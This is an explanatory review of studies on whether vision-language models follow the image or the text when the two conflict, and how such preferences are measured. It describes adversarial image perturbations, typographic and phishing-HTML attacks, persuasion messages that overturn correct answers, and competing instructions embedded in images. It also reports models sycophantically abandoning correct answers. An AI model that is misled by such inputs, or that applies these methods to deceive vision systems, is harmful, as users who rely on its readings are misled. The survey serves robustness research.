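# Which modality vision-language models trust when image and text conflict, and what that says about adversarial images

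## Vision-language models, conflicting inputs and adversarial images

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about scanned documents and steer web browsers from screenshots. Much of the literature calls them multimodal large language models and calls each type of input, here image or text, a modality. Often the text is only a question, and the answer has to come from the image. But sometimes the text also includes a passage, a caption or a page's source code that supports a different answer from the image. Models differ in which input they then follow, and researchers call a model's tendency to follow one over the other its modality preference. They mostly measure it on ordinary images and passages. An attacker, however, can alter a photograph so that a model misreads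 it, and then the passage may be the correct input.

### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model uses a large language model to write its answers. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The language model can't take raw pixels as input, so an image must first be converted into vectors of the same kind.

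*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) documents an open model with the common three-part design. A vision encoder extracts a representation of the image, a projector maps it into the language model's space, and the language model combines it with the text and generates the answer. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small square patches and outputs a vector for each. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using photographs resized to 448 by 448 pixels. The encoder cuts each photograph into 1,024 patches, the projector merges every block of four into one, and the language model receives 256 vectors of 3,584 numbers each. It passes them through 28 layers together with the text and then scores 152,064 possible next tokens. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026),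 image vectors in this family of models enter the context in the same way as word vectors.

Not every model works this way. OpenFlamingo, which Schlarmann and Hein attacked in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023), has extra "cross-attention" layers through which the language model uses the image features as it generates text. Some newer models have no separate pre-trained encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) studies these models but still describes the attached encoder as the dominant design. A survey, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), likewise finds that most contemporary systems combine an encoder, a connector and a language model.

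When image vectors and words are in the same sequence, nothing in the design determines which the model follows if they conflict. The layers can use both, and the model learns in training how much to rely on each. In the common design, the language model learns from text alone before developers attach an image encoder, so it already has many expectations about the world that don't come from images.

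### Three kinds of conflict

The conflict most relevant to modality preference is between an image and its accompanying text. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses the example of asking what colour the sky is when the photograph shows clear blue and the passage describes an overcast grey. Such conflicts also occur outside experiments. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) describes systems that retrieve product pages, encyclopedia entries or captions of similar photographs to help answer a question about an image. The search can return text about something similar but not the same, and the image can be blurred or badly lit. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports a "blind faith in text" among the models tested, includes a malicious case in which a phishing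 site can put one brand's name in its HTML code while the screenshot shows another's.

These studies differ in whether they treat one input as correct. Barua and colleagues treat neither answer as correct, because they want to know how a model resolves the conflict, not how accurate it is. Basavaraj and Chandel pair a true image with a document containing a false claim. In an attack on the image, the image is false and the text is true, and a model may not behave the same way in that case.

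An image can also conflict with what the model remembers from training, even without misleading text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to a chicken, then asked five leading models of the time to count the stripes or legs. All five scored 100% on the unmodified pictures. On the modified ones, average accuracy across seven subject areas fell to 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers were familiar but wrong, such as three stripes or two legs. Experimenters can mistake this effect for a preference between modalities. If a text passage agrees with what the model already believed, the model may give the answer in the passage without relying on it. To guard against this, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, ask each question five times without any evidence and keep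 it only if all five answers agree. They then know what the model remembers and can choose evidence that contradicts it.

The remaining conflict is within the image, between what it shows and the words visible in it. In a typographic attack, for example, a handwritten note reading "phone" is stuck on a coffee mug, and a model shown a photograph of the mug may identify it as a phone. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,162 real photographs of such attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites its result as an average accuracy drop of 26% over 99 models. The written word reaches the model through the image encoder, so a model misled by the note is following its image input, even though the error looks like trust in text. The attack requires only a pen, whereas the adversarial images below require computation.

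### Log-odds

Counting how often a model sides with the text is a crude measure, since a narrow call and a confident one count the same. Several studies therefore use log-odds. Take the sky again, with grey and blue as the two candidate answers, and suppose that a model with both the passage and the photograph in front of it gives grey a probability of 0.8 and blue 0.2. The odds of grey against blue are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In general:

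log-odds = log [ P(answer the text supports) / P(answer the image supports) ]

Barua and colleagues put the probability of the text's answer in the numerator of the log-ratio, as do Basavaraj and Chandel. A positive value means that the model leans towards the text's answer, a negative value that it leans towards the image's, and zero that it is evenly split. The further the value is from zero, the stronger the leaning. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.20, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 2.94. Real answers often run to several tokens, and a longer answer is less probable simply because its probability is a product of more numbers below one, so Barua and colleagues average the log-probability over an answer's tokens before they compare.

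The other reason for using the logarithm is that independent pieces of evidence multiply odds, so they add in log-odds. This makes it possible to measure how far each input moved the model. Suppose the same model, given only the question, says blue with probability 0.8. Its log-odds are −1.39, which is the prior. With the passage alone, it says grey with probability 0.8, or +1.39, so the passage moved it by 2.77, which is the text evidence. With the photograph alone, it says blue with probability 0.95, or −2.94, so the photograph moved it by −1.55, which is the image evidence. The model is more confident after the photograph than after the passage, but the passage moved it further, because much of its confidence in blue came from the prior.

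### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image plus a small change that an attacker has computed so that the model misreads it. Write x for the original image and δ for the change:

x_adv = x + δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Colour values in a standard digital image run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys the field and gives the general form, in which other limits can replace this one, such as a cap on how many pixels may change. The definition needs some limit because without it the attacker could swap in a different photograph, and the result would be an ordinary conflict item.

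Perturbation budgets vary a good deal between studies, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the budgets match. Schlarmann and Hein used 1/255 and 4/255 because they were considering attacks on an honest user, who shows the model somebody else's image and should notice nothing wrong with it. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, found perturbations at 8/255 almost imperceptible and those at 0.2 (51/255) plainly visible for two of their three attack methods. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, describe their perturbations as imperceptible to humans, but they tested budgets from 0.05 to 0.2.

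In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the model to get the image wrong, and so looks for the δ within the budget that makes the correct answer as improbable as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and looks for the δ that makes that answer as probable as possible. Zini and colleagues illustrate the targeted version with a picture of a military tank that a model describes as an ambulance, and Schlarmann and Hein made a model caption ordinary photographs with a request to reset one's password. Targeted attacks are much harder. In the experiments of Zini and colleagues, untargeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model, while targeted attacks succeeded less than half the time on every model.

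Whether an attack is targeted matters when the image conflicts with text. A targeted attack produces something close to a conflict item, in which the image supports the attacker's answer and the text supports the true one, so it makes sense to measure the log-odds between the two. An untargeted attack has no specified competing answer. It may remove the image evidence, much as heavy blur would, or push the model towards an answer that nobody chose.

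Attacks also differ in how much of the model they use. An attacker who has the model's weights (the white-box setting, as opposed to black-box, where the internals are hidden) can compute gradients through the whole model, from the words of the answer back through the language model and the connector to the pixels. The prompt is part of that computation. The attacker can also ignore the answer and use only the image encoder, pushing its vectors far from those of the original image or close to those of another image so that the language model produces a wrong answer. This takes far less computation. In the four models that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

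A corrupted encoder output does not guarantee a wrong answer, though. Arokiaraj and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 photographs as a coconut, working first on the encoder alone and then with the captioning prompt in place. They class only 38 photographs as susceptible, meaning that the encoder stage largely reached its goal and the word appeared in the caption. In a sample of the photographs they class as resistant, the connector's output vectors had also moved towards "coconut". They call this shift comparable, but it was smaller, with the word climbing 3,619 places in the vocabulary ranking against 5,724 for the susceptible photographs. These results come from one model and one target caption, but they are a reason to distinguish damage to the encoder's output from damage to the answer, since the language model produces the answer and has other information to use.

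### Does the preference carry over to an attack?

An adversarial image may appear alongside a truthful passage. The question is then whether the model's preference for image or text, measured beforehand on unaltered inputs, predicts how much harm the image will do.

Intuitively, an adversarial image should affect a model less if the model relies mostly on the text than if it relies mostly on the image. Cui and colleagues' finding that extra context in the prompt reduces the effect of adversarial images gives this some support. *PDA* (2026), a defence that rewords the text input, starts from a related idea: the output depends on both inputs, so changing the text can counteract a change to the image. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a model's decision amplifies changes in the modality it prefers, which makes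 attacks on that modality more effective.

The same analysis also depends on how vulnerable the modality is, which a preference does not measure. Conflict tests show how a model treats ordinary photographs, perhaps with some blur added. An attacker searches the changes the budget allows for the one that moves the model furthest, and there is no particular reason to expect the resulting image evidence to stay within the range that ordinary photographs cover. An attacker who computes through the whole model can even include the truthful passage in the calculation and look for a perturbation that overcomes it. Barua and colleagues trace much of the "blind faith in text" to passages that carried stronger evidence than the pictures. A model that follows text for that reason does not discount images as such, so an image optimised to carry strong evidence could well change its answer.

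## How a model's preference between image and text is measured

Researchers measure modality preference by giving a model items in which the image and text conflict and recording which one its answers follow. The result is usually one number per model, but it depends on the experimenters' choices, and two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, mostly followed the image when given everyday photographs with false passages. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, found that it followed the image on only 15% of their items.

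### A conflict test step by step

Each test starts with an image question whose answer is known. Deng and colleagues took most of their questions from existing benchmarks. They used 1,000 about photographs, 1,000 about scanned documents and 1,000 about mathematical figures, plus 2,500 webpages whose brand the model had to identify. In one typical photograph question, the model must name the brand of skis a man is using, which is Fischer.

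Next, researchers need a passage that supports a different answer. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the image, the question and the correct answer, and asked for two short, similarly worded descriptions. One had to lead a reader who couldn't see the image to the right answer, and the other to a wrong one. A false passage for the skier states that the name Rossignol is clearly visible on the side of his skis. The team also paired each question with an unrelated Wikipedia passage. Without the true passages, a model that ignored all text would score best, even though it would fail to use text that helps.

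Deng and colleagues next test the model on each input alone. GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions correctly when given only the accurate descriptions of the photographs and 18% when given only the false ones, so most of the false passages misled the model when it had no other information. The researchers then drop every item on which the model gives the same answer from the image alone as from the text alone, because the two inputs don't conflict on those items.

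Other teams handle this check differently. Zhang and colleagues used several weak models to remove items that were too hard to understand, had three people cross-check each remaining item, and report that every model they tested scored above 95% from either input alone. Barua and colleagues kept all their items but reported how often each input alone favoured its intended answer. The passage did so on 92–96% of items and the image on 69–91%, depending on the model and the dataset. If the image alone already leads a model to favour Rossignol, its choice of Rossignol with both inputs doesn't show how it resolves conflicts, because the inputs didn't conflict for that model.

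Finally, the model gets both inputs and the question, and the researchers sort its reply into text, image or other. Deng and colleagues compare the reply with the answers the model gave from each input alone, not with the benchmark's answer. If a model misreads the brand of the skis as Salomon and still says Salomon after reading the passage, the reply counts as image-following even though it is wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure preference, and the team reports accuracy separately.

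The rule keeps an item with an accurate passage only if the image-only and text-only answers differ. Since the text-only answer is usually right, they differ mostly when the model has misread the image. Following the text is then often sensible, so a high rate of text-following on accurate passages is weak evidence of "blind faith".

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) adds a condition in which the image and the text agree. The four models it tested did well on each input alone and on agreeing pairs, and their answers shifted substantially only when the text contradicted the image. The mere presence of extra text therefore probably did not cause the shift.

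### Counting replies

Let T be the number of replies that agree with the text and I the number that agree with the image. Deng and colleagues define the text preference ratio as

text preference ratio = T / (T + I)

Zhang and colleagues use the mirror image of this, I / (T + I), and call it the Vision Ratio. The two always add up to 1. Lee and colleagues subtract one rate from the other and call the result the normalised image-over-text gap:

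gap = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

It runs from −100, where every reply that takes a side follows the text, to +100, where every such reply follows the image. On the same counts it carries exactly the same information as the ratio. If r is the text preference ratio, then T / (T + I) = r and I / (T + I) = 1 − r, so

gap = 100 × [(1 − r) − r] = 100 × (1 − 2r)

Suppose a model answers 80 conflict items and gives 40 text answers, 32 image answers and 8 others. The text preference ratio is 40 / (40 + 32), or 55.6%. The gap is 100 × (32 − 40) / 72 = −11.1, which equals 100 × (1 − 2 × 0.556) up to rounding. By both measures, the model leans mildly towards text.

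The 8 other replies don't affect either number. A model that gave 10 text answers, 8 image answers and 62 other replies would also score 55.6% and −11.1, although it followed neither input on most items.

The normalised gap can hide how often a model follows neither source. Lee and colleagues publish it alongside the plain difference between the rates at which a model follows each source. In one of their tests, the passage came first and the image second, and both contradicted what the model remembered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OmniVinci had similar normalised gaps, 84.6 and 86.6, but their plain differences were 27.6 and 66.9 percentage points. Dividing the plain difference by the normalised gap gives the share of items on which the model followed either source, about 33% for Claude and 77% for OmniVinci. On roughly two thirds of the items, Claude's replies counted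 for neither source. Some of those replies were probably the answer it remembered from training, which is a third option in this test.

The two teams count replies differently, so it isn't safe to convert a published gap into a ratio, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues ask for three free-form replies to each item and count a source as followed only if every reply contains the source's answer or is contained in it. Deng and colleagues take a single reply at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. An item on which the model wavers between the image's answer and the text's counts as "other" under the first rule and as image or text under the second.

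A single ratio between two inputs is not enough for models that also take audio. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) gives such models text, an image and a sound clip that each support a different answer, and defines the preference for each input as the probability that the model's answer agrees with that input.

### Averaging log-odds

Instead of counting replies, researchers can average the log-odds over all the items. Basavaraj and Chandel turn this average into what they call the Trust Index:

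Trust Index = exp[ (LO₁ + LO₂ + … + LO_N) / N ]

Here N is the number of items, and LO_i is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer on item i when the model has both inputs. The Trust Index is the exponential of the average log-odds, which equals the geometric mean of the odds. A Trust Index of 2 means that the text's answer is, on this average, twice as probable as the image's, and a value of 1 means that the model favors neither. Basavaraj and Chandel label a model text-biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 1, and image-biased only if the whole interval is below 1.

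The Trust Index and the count can point in opposite directions. Take ten items, six with log-odds of −0.5 and four with log-odds of +3. The model prefers the image's answer on six of the ten, so the text preference ratio is 40% and the gap is +20. But the mean log-odds are (6 × −0.5 + 4 × 3) / 10 = 0.9, and exp(0.9) is about 2.5, which reads as text bias. (With only ten items the confidence interval would still include 1, so Basavaraj and Chandel's rule would withhold the label. With several hundred items in the same proportions it would not.)

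The count and the log-odds are both correct. The model sides with the image more often, but its preference is weak when it does and strong when it sides with the text. The count describes what a user would see, while the log-odds also show how small a shift would change the six image answers.

Log-odds have no upper limit, so a few very confident items can dominate the average. If the four text items were at +10 instead of +3, the Trust Index would rise from 2.5 to about 40, although no answer would change. Barua and colleagues limit this effect in their plots by converting each item's log-odds into a probability before averaging. The mean probability of the text's answer would then rise only from 0.61 to 0.63. No single summary replaces the item-level values, and they fit their statistical model to those values rather than to an average.

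Using log-odds also assumes that the model has a reasonable chance of giving one of the two answers. Barua and colleagues found that this assumption failed for Gemma3-4B, an open model from Google. It tended to start its reply with a capital letter, so it would say "No" while giving almost no probability to the "no" that the researchers were scoring. In a check on 90 items, the two candidate answers together typically had a probability of about 3 in 100 million at the point where they first differed. The ratio of two such small probabilities may reflect capitalization more than the model's preference between image and text. When the researchers put "The answer is" before the candidates, their combined probability rose to about 0.6.

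### Preferring an answer rather than an input

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, the accompanying passage describes a cat, and the model answers "cat". The model may have followed the passage, or it may tend to answer "cat" regardless of the input. If it does, the experiment has measured a bias toward one answer rather than trust in text.

Basavaraj and Chandel separate the two with what they call counterfactual flip pairs. Each item with a picture of a dog and a passage about a cat has a partner with a picture of a cat and a passage about a dog. A model that says cat and then dog has followed the text both times. A model that says dog and then cat has followed the image both times. A model that says cat both times has named the same concept regardless of where it came from, and Basavaraj and Chandel attribute this to a concept prior. They ran 816 such pairs, drawn from their benchmark GIB-200K,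 on four open models:

| Model | Text in both items | Image in both items | Same concept in both items |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-Qwen-0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% |

The models therefore showed no consistent preference for either input on between 28% and 41% of the pairs. LLaVA-1.6 followed its concept prior as often as it followed the text.

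A test in one direction only can count a concept-prior pair as either text-following or image-following, depending on which of the two items it includes. For example, a model that says cat both times follows the text on the dog picture and the image on the cat picture. Basavaraj and Chandel's claim that a one-way test would have counted all these pairs as text-following is therefore too strong.

If a test includes both versions of each conflict, with the two concepts swapped between image and text, the concept prior adds equally to T and I and pulls the ratio towards 50%. For LLaVA-1.6, the text preference ratio would be about 61% over all pairs and about 69% over those where the model consistently followed one input. The concept prior therefore hides part of a real preference in a balanced test, and it produces a spurious preference in an unbalanced one, for instance when the false passages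 tend to name more common things than the images show. A language model asked to invent a plausible wrong answer could easily write such passages.

Another way to control for this is to measure the prior, meaning any lean towards one answer before the model has seen either input. Lee and colleagues keep only questions for which they have established what the model remembers, and they also use every pair of conflicting passages twice. The first passage appears as text and the second as an image in one run, and the formats are swapped in the other. If one passage is simply more persuasive, it helps the text in one run and the image in the other.

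Controls of this kind reduce the number of usable questions. Lee and colleagues could keep between 589 and 4,049 of the 9,544 questions in one of their two datasets, depending on the model, for the simpler test with one piece of evidence. For the test with two conflicting pieces, they had between 135 and 972 pairs. The filter depends on what each model remembers, so the models also answer different questions, which may account for some of the difference between their scores.

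### Passages that state the answer

A false passage about the skier contains the word Rossignol, while in the photograph the model has to find and read a logo that may be small and at an angle. The text therefore has an advantage even if the model has no preference for text over images. Barua and colleagues found that, on unaltered inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for every model and dataset they tried.

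Requiring the model to answer correctly from each input alone doesn't ensure that it is equally certain about both. A model may get Fischer from the photograph with a probability of 0.6 and Rossignol from the passage with a probability of 0.99. Both answers pass the check, but the passage could easily win because the model is more certain about it. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) therefore explains a model's choices by both its stable preference for one modality and its uncertainty about each input in the particular case. The ratio of text answers to image answers mixes these two factors. Separating them requires measuring the evidence from each input and then estimating how much weight the model gives it. Barua and colleagues did this and concluded that two of their four models give more weight to image evidence than to text evidence.

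Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using images of text, black letters on a white background, so the same passage can appear as typed words or as an image. Any difference in the model's answers must then come from the format. This is the cleanest control in these studies, but the model has to read words in the image rather than recognise an object, so the results may not apply to photographs.

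### The order of the options and the wording of the question

Many tests ask the model to choose between two lettered options, and models often favour one position. Suppose the content alone would give log-odds of L for the text's answer, and the model adds b to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The measured log-odds for the text's answer are then L + b when it is first and L − b when it is second. Basavaraj and Chandel use the average of the two, which is L, in the Trust Index. Averaging removes the position effect as long as the effect is a fixed addition to the log-odds.

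Zhang and colleagues also ask each question in both orders, but they keep an item only if the model chooses the same answer both times and count the rest as "other". On the same assumption, the model is consistent only when L is further from zero than b. If L = 0.5 and b = 1, the two orders give 1.5 and −0.5, so the model changes its answer and the item goes into "other". This rule tends to remove items on which the model's preference is weak and keep those on which it is strong. That can bias the ratio if the weak preferences mostly favor one modality, like the six image answers in the example above.

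The question can name the input the answer should come from or leave it open. The skier question mentions neither the photograph nor the passage. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) named the input. They paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. They built the pairs from five image collections by giving each picture a randomly chosen false label, and first measured how well four models could report each input on its own.

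Accuracy fell in almost every case when the inputs conflicted, and most wrong answers were the label from the input that the question had not asked about. Two of the models lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image, so they had trouble ignoring the image. A test in which the image is always right can't detect this, because a model that ignores the text does well on it. Hua and colleagues therefore present their result as a complement to that of Deng and colleagues, whose conflicts had the correct answer in the image.

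A question that names the input to use has a correct answer, so a wrong answer shows that the model couldn't separate the image from the text or didn't follow the instruction. An open question shows which input the model uses by default. A model might rely heavily on text by default and still describe the image accurately when asked.

Some prompts only tell the model where to look, which puts them between a fully open question and one that names an input. Studies disagree about how much effect these prompts have. When Deng and colleagues replaced a request to focus on the text with a request to focus on the image, the average text preference ratio of Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%. With the same model, Zhang and colleagues found that an instruction to rely on the image raised the share of image answers from 15% to 32%. The two studies used different items and wording, and either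 could explain the discrepancy.

Lee and colleagues told models to consider the text and the image jointly. With the image first, this instruction raised the gap for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, from 1.8 to 71.3, a strong lean towards the image. Even a mild instruction can therefore change the measured preference. Deng and colleagues warned the models in all their tests that the text may contain errors, so their ratios may understate how much the models would trust text without the warning.

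### Forced choices and free replies

Log-odds and two-option questions limit the model to two answers, but users typically see free-form text. To test how well the two kinds of response agree, Barua and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions, letting them reason before choosing a letter. They then repeated the questions with the letters swapped and kept the 75–80% of pairs on which the model chose the same answer both times.

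The choice after reasoning agreed with the sign of the log-odds in 75–82% of the remaining cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 82–94% in the third of cases with the strongest log-odds, but only 63–69% in the weakest third. Log-odds are therefore a fair guide to a model's answer when they are far from zero, and a poor one near it. Reasoning rarely overturned a strong preference, but the test offered only two answers, so it did not measure how often a model would write something else.

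Zhang and colleagues came closer to free replies by prompting four models to explain their reasoning on 100 items. Three annotators judged from each explanation whether the model was relying on the image or the text. Their figures differed from the Vision Ratio by 2.7 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues describe this as agreement with human preference, but the annotators labelled the models' explanations rather than giving their own answers to the conflicts. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

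Free-form replies are harder to score because someone has to interpret them. Deng and colleagues keep an item as a conflict if the two single-input answers don't match exactly, so "blue" and "light blue" could count as disagreeing. Basavaraj and Chandel avoid this by asking only questions with a fixed list of possible answers, such as eleven colours, and taking the first listed word that appears in the reply. This makes scoring exact but limits the test to simple questions.

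Free replies are sometimes the only option. Basavaraj and Chandel also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed Google model whose interface doesn't provide token probabilities, so they could count its answers but not compute a Trust Index for it.

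## Which models follow the text and which follow the image

Deng and colleagues tested ten models, and the phrase "blind faith in text" describes some of them well and others badly. When a false passage contradicted a photograph, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text's answer on 85.5% of the items where it gave either the text's answer or the image's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did so on 9.6%. For some models, the preference also depended on the task. Qwen2-VL-7B leaned towards the image on photographs and towards the text on mathematical figures, so a label such as "text-following" only makes sense for a model on a particular test.

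### Ten models on four tasks

The table gives the text preference ratio, as a percentage, for items with false text. On the webpage task, the false text is HTML code that names the wrong brand. All ten models date from 2024.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures | Webpages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
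| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74.4 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 40.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

Eight of the ten models mostly followed the text on mathematical figures, but only three did on webpages. Claude Haiku followed the text 83% of the time on photographs and 6% of the time on webpages.

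Deng and colleagues conclude that open models trust text more than proprietary ones, which is true on average but has large exceptions. Qwen2-VL-7B is open and followed false text about photographs roughly as often as GPT-4o. Claude Haiku is proprietary and followed it more often than every open model except the smallest LLaVA-NeXT. Within the LLaVA-NeXT family, larger models trusted text somewhat less. The ratio fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion on photographs, but only from 87.8% to 82.7% on documents.

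Following false text lowers accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79.5% of the photograph questions correctly with no passage and 28.7% with a false one. GPT-4o fell from 78.4% to 70.8%, while Claude Sonnet rose slightly, from 66.9% to 68.2%. The harm came from text that offered a false answer to the question, not from extra text in itself. Accurate passages raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 92.3%, and random Wikipedia passages left it at 79.4%. As an intermediate case, Deng and colleagues used a keyword search to pick the Wikipedia passages most relevant to each question. These passages were unrelated to the photograph, yet Molmo-7B-D's text preference ratio on them was above 10%.

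False text cut Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs from 85.5% to 50.8%, although the model's text preference ratio was only 29.2%. If every reply had matched either the image's answer or the text's, and the model had kept the image's answer on 71% of items, its accuracy should have been about 60%. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither, and these probably account for much of the shortfall. So a low text preference ratio doesn't mean that false text is harmless.

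The same model followed false passages more often than accurate ones (29% against 13%), which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that it can't tell good text from bad. Their exact-match rule could also explain this. When the passage is accurate, the image-only and text-only answers may differ only in wording, and the rule then counts a model that keeps the image-only wording as following the image.

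On webpages, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 41.4% when the HTML named the wrong brand, while Qwen2-VL-7B's dropped only from 89.7% to 86.5%. A phishing filter built on Molmo would therefore misidentify the brand on more than half of such pages.

Small models from 2025 and 2026 vary in much the same way. *Grounding on Request* (2026) covers Google's Gemma-3-4B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. All three favoured the text on the COCO-CF benchmark, but both Qwen models favoured the image on two others, Ground-CF and ColorSwap.

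### Harder questions push models towards the image

Some of the variation between tasks comes from how hard each input is to use. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) built five sets of conflicts and graded the items by difficulty. In one set, the model sees a drawing of a network of points and lines and a table listing which points are joined, and must decide whether two points are connected. They edited the table to imply the opposite answer from the drawing. In another set, the model must find the roots of a polynomial (the values where its curve crosses zero) from a plot and a formula in which one root is wrong. The other sets cover the curvature of functions, physics and chemistry questions, and the positions of objects in photographs.

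One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.2-90B and two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and counted only the questions a model answered correctly when image and text agreed. Its bias score is the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text. The score ranged from +56.8 to −74.4, depending on the model and the task.

On small networks, the models mostly followed the table, but on networks with 32 lines or more, most relied on the drawing alone. They strongly favoured the formula for polynomials of degree 1 and moved towards the plot from degree 2 upwards. This makes sense, because a linear equation takes one step to solve, whereas a cubic is laborious and the plot still shows where the curve crosses zero.

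Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that models follow whichever input they find easier to use. To check, they showed the models the same conflicts and asked which input would be easier. The stronger models mostly named the input they had followed. When the prediction was poor, the models' explanations usually referred to the general type of task and not to the specific item.

The trend didn't hold everywhere. On the curvature task, all five models favoured the text overall, and the two Qwen models showed no clear shift with difficulty. Difficulty there meant the number of characters in the formula, which is a rough guide to how hard the formula is to use and has little to do with the plot. On the science questions, greater difficulty mainly led to more wrong answers.

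### Arguments and instructions in the text

False text can also include arguments for a wrong answer. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. They then sent each model a message defending the wrong option that the models had found most plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages in four styles: plain repetition, a logical-sounding argument, a claim to expertise and an emotional appeal. In one item, the highest bird in the photograph is flying, but the message was written as if by a data scientist whose image analysis had confirmed that its wings were folded.

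After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. GPT-4o mini kept only 16.3% of its correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.4%, while GPT-4o kept 69.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.6%. Models also differed in which styles they resisted. GPT-4o kept 80–87% of its answers against the three more elaborate styles but only 26.4% against repetition, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 81.8% against repetition but only 42.6% against the logical argument.

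The filter leaves only questions that all 11 models found easy, so the image evidence should have been fairly strong, which makes the drop more striking. However, the messages came from the user and said outright that the correct answer was wrong. A model may have changed its answer because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, and not because it treated the text as better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested on messages it had written itself, which may or may not have helped it.

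*Render Before Reading* (2026) tests obedience more directly by using instructions instead of claims. It gave six models two incompatible instructions, one as ordinary text and one as words inside an image. The models almost always followed an instruction when they received only one. When they received both, every model was more likely to follow the one in the text, from about 2 times as likely for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as likely for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. Instructions aren't true or false, so these figures measure which input a model obeys and may not carry over to which input it believes.

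### Text that agrees with what the model expects

False text should be most persuasive when it describes what a model already expects to see. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, tested this on 12 models with 4,026 questions, built from about 800 images that violate common sense. The questions have three levels:

- Level 1 pairs an unusual image, such as an object in the wrong colour, with a neutral question.
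- Level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a prompt that makes a false claim about it.
- Level 3 pairs an unusual image with a prompt claiming that everything is as usual.

On multiple-choice questions at level 3, Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.4% of the time and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 50.7% of the time. Nine of the twelve models scored within six points of their level 1 accuracy, and two of those nine improved. The other three, Seed 1.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-3-12B, each lost more than ten points. These results don't really support Wang and colleagues' claim that most models degrade significantly at level 3.

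On open-ended questions, all twelve models scored 3 to 13 points lower at level 3 than at level 1. Multiple-choice questions already list the expected answer as an option, which may be why asserting it in the prompt adds little. The format had an even larger effect at level 2, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 74.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly and 40.4% of open-ended ones.

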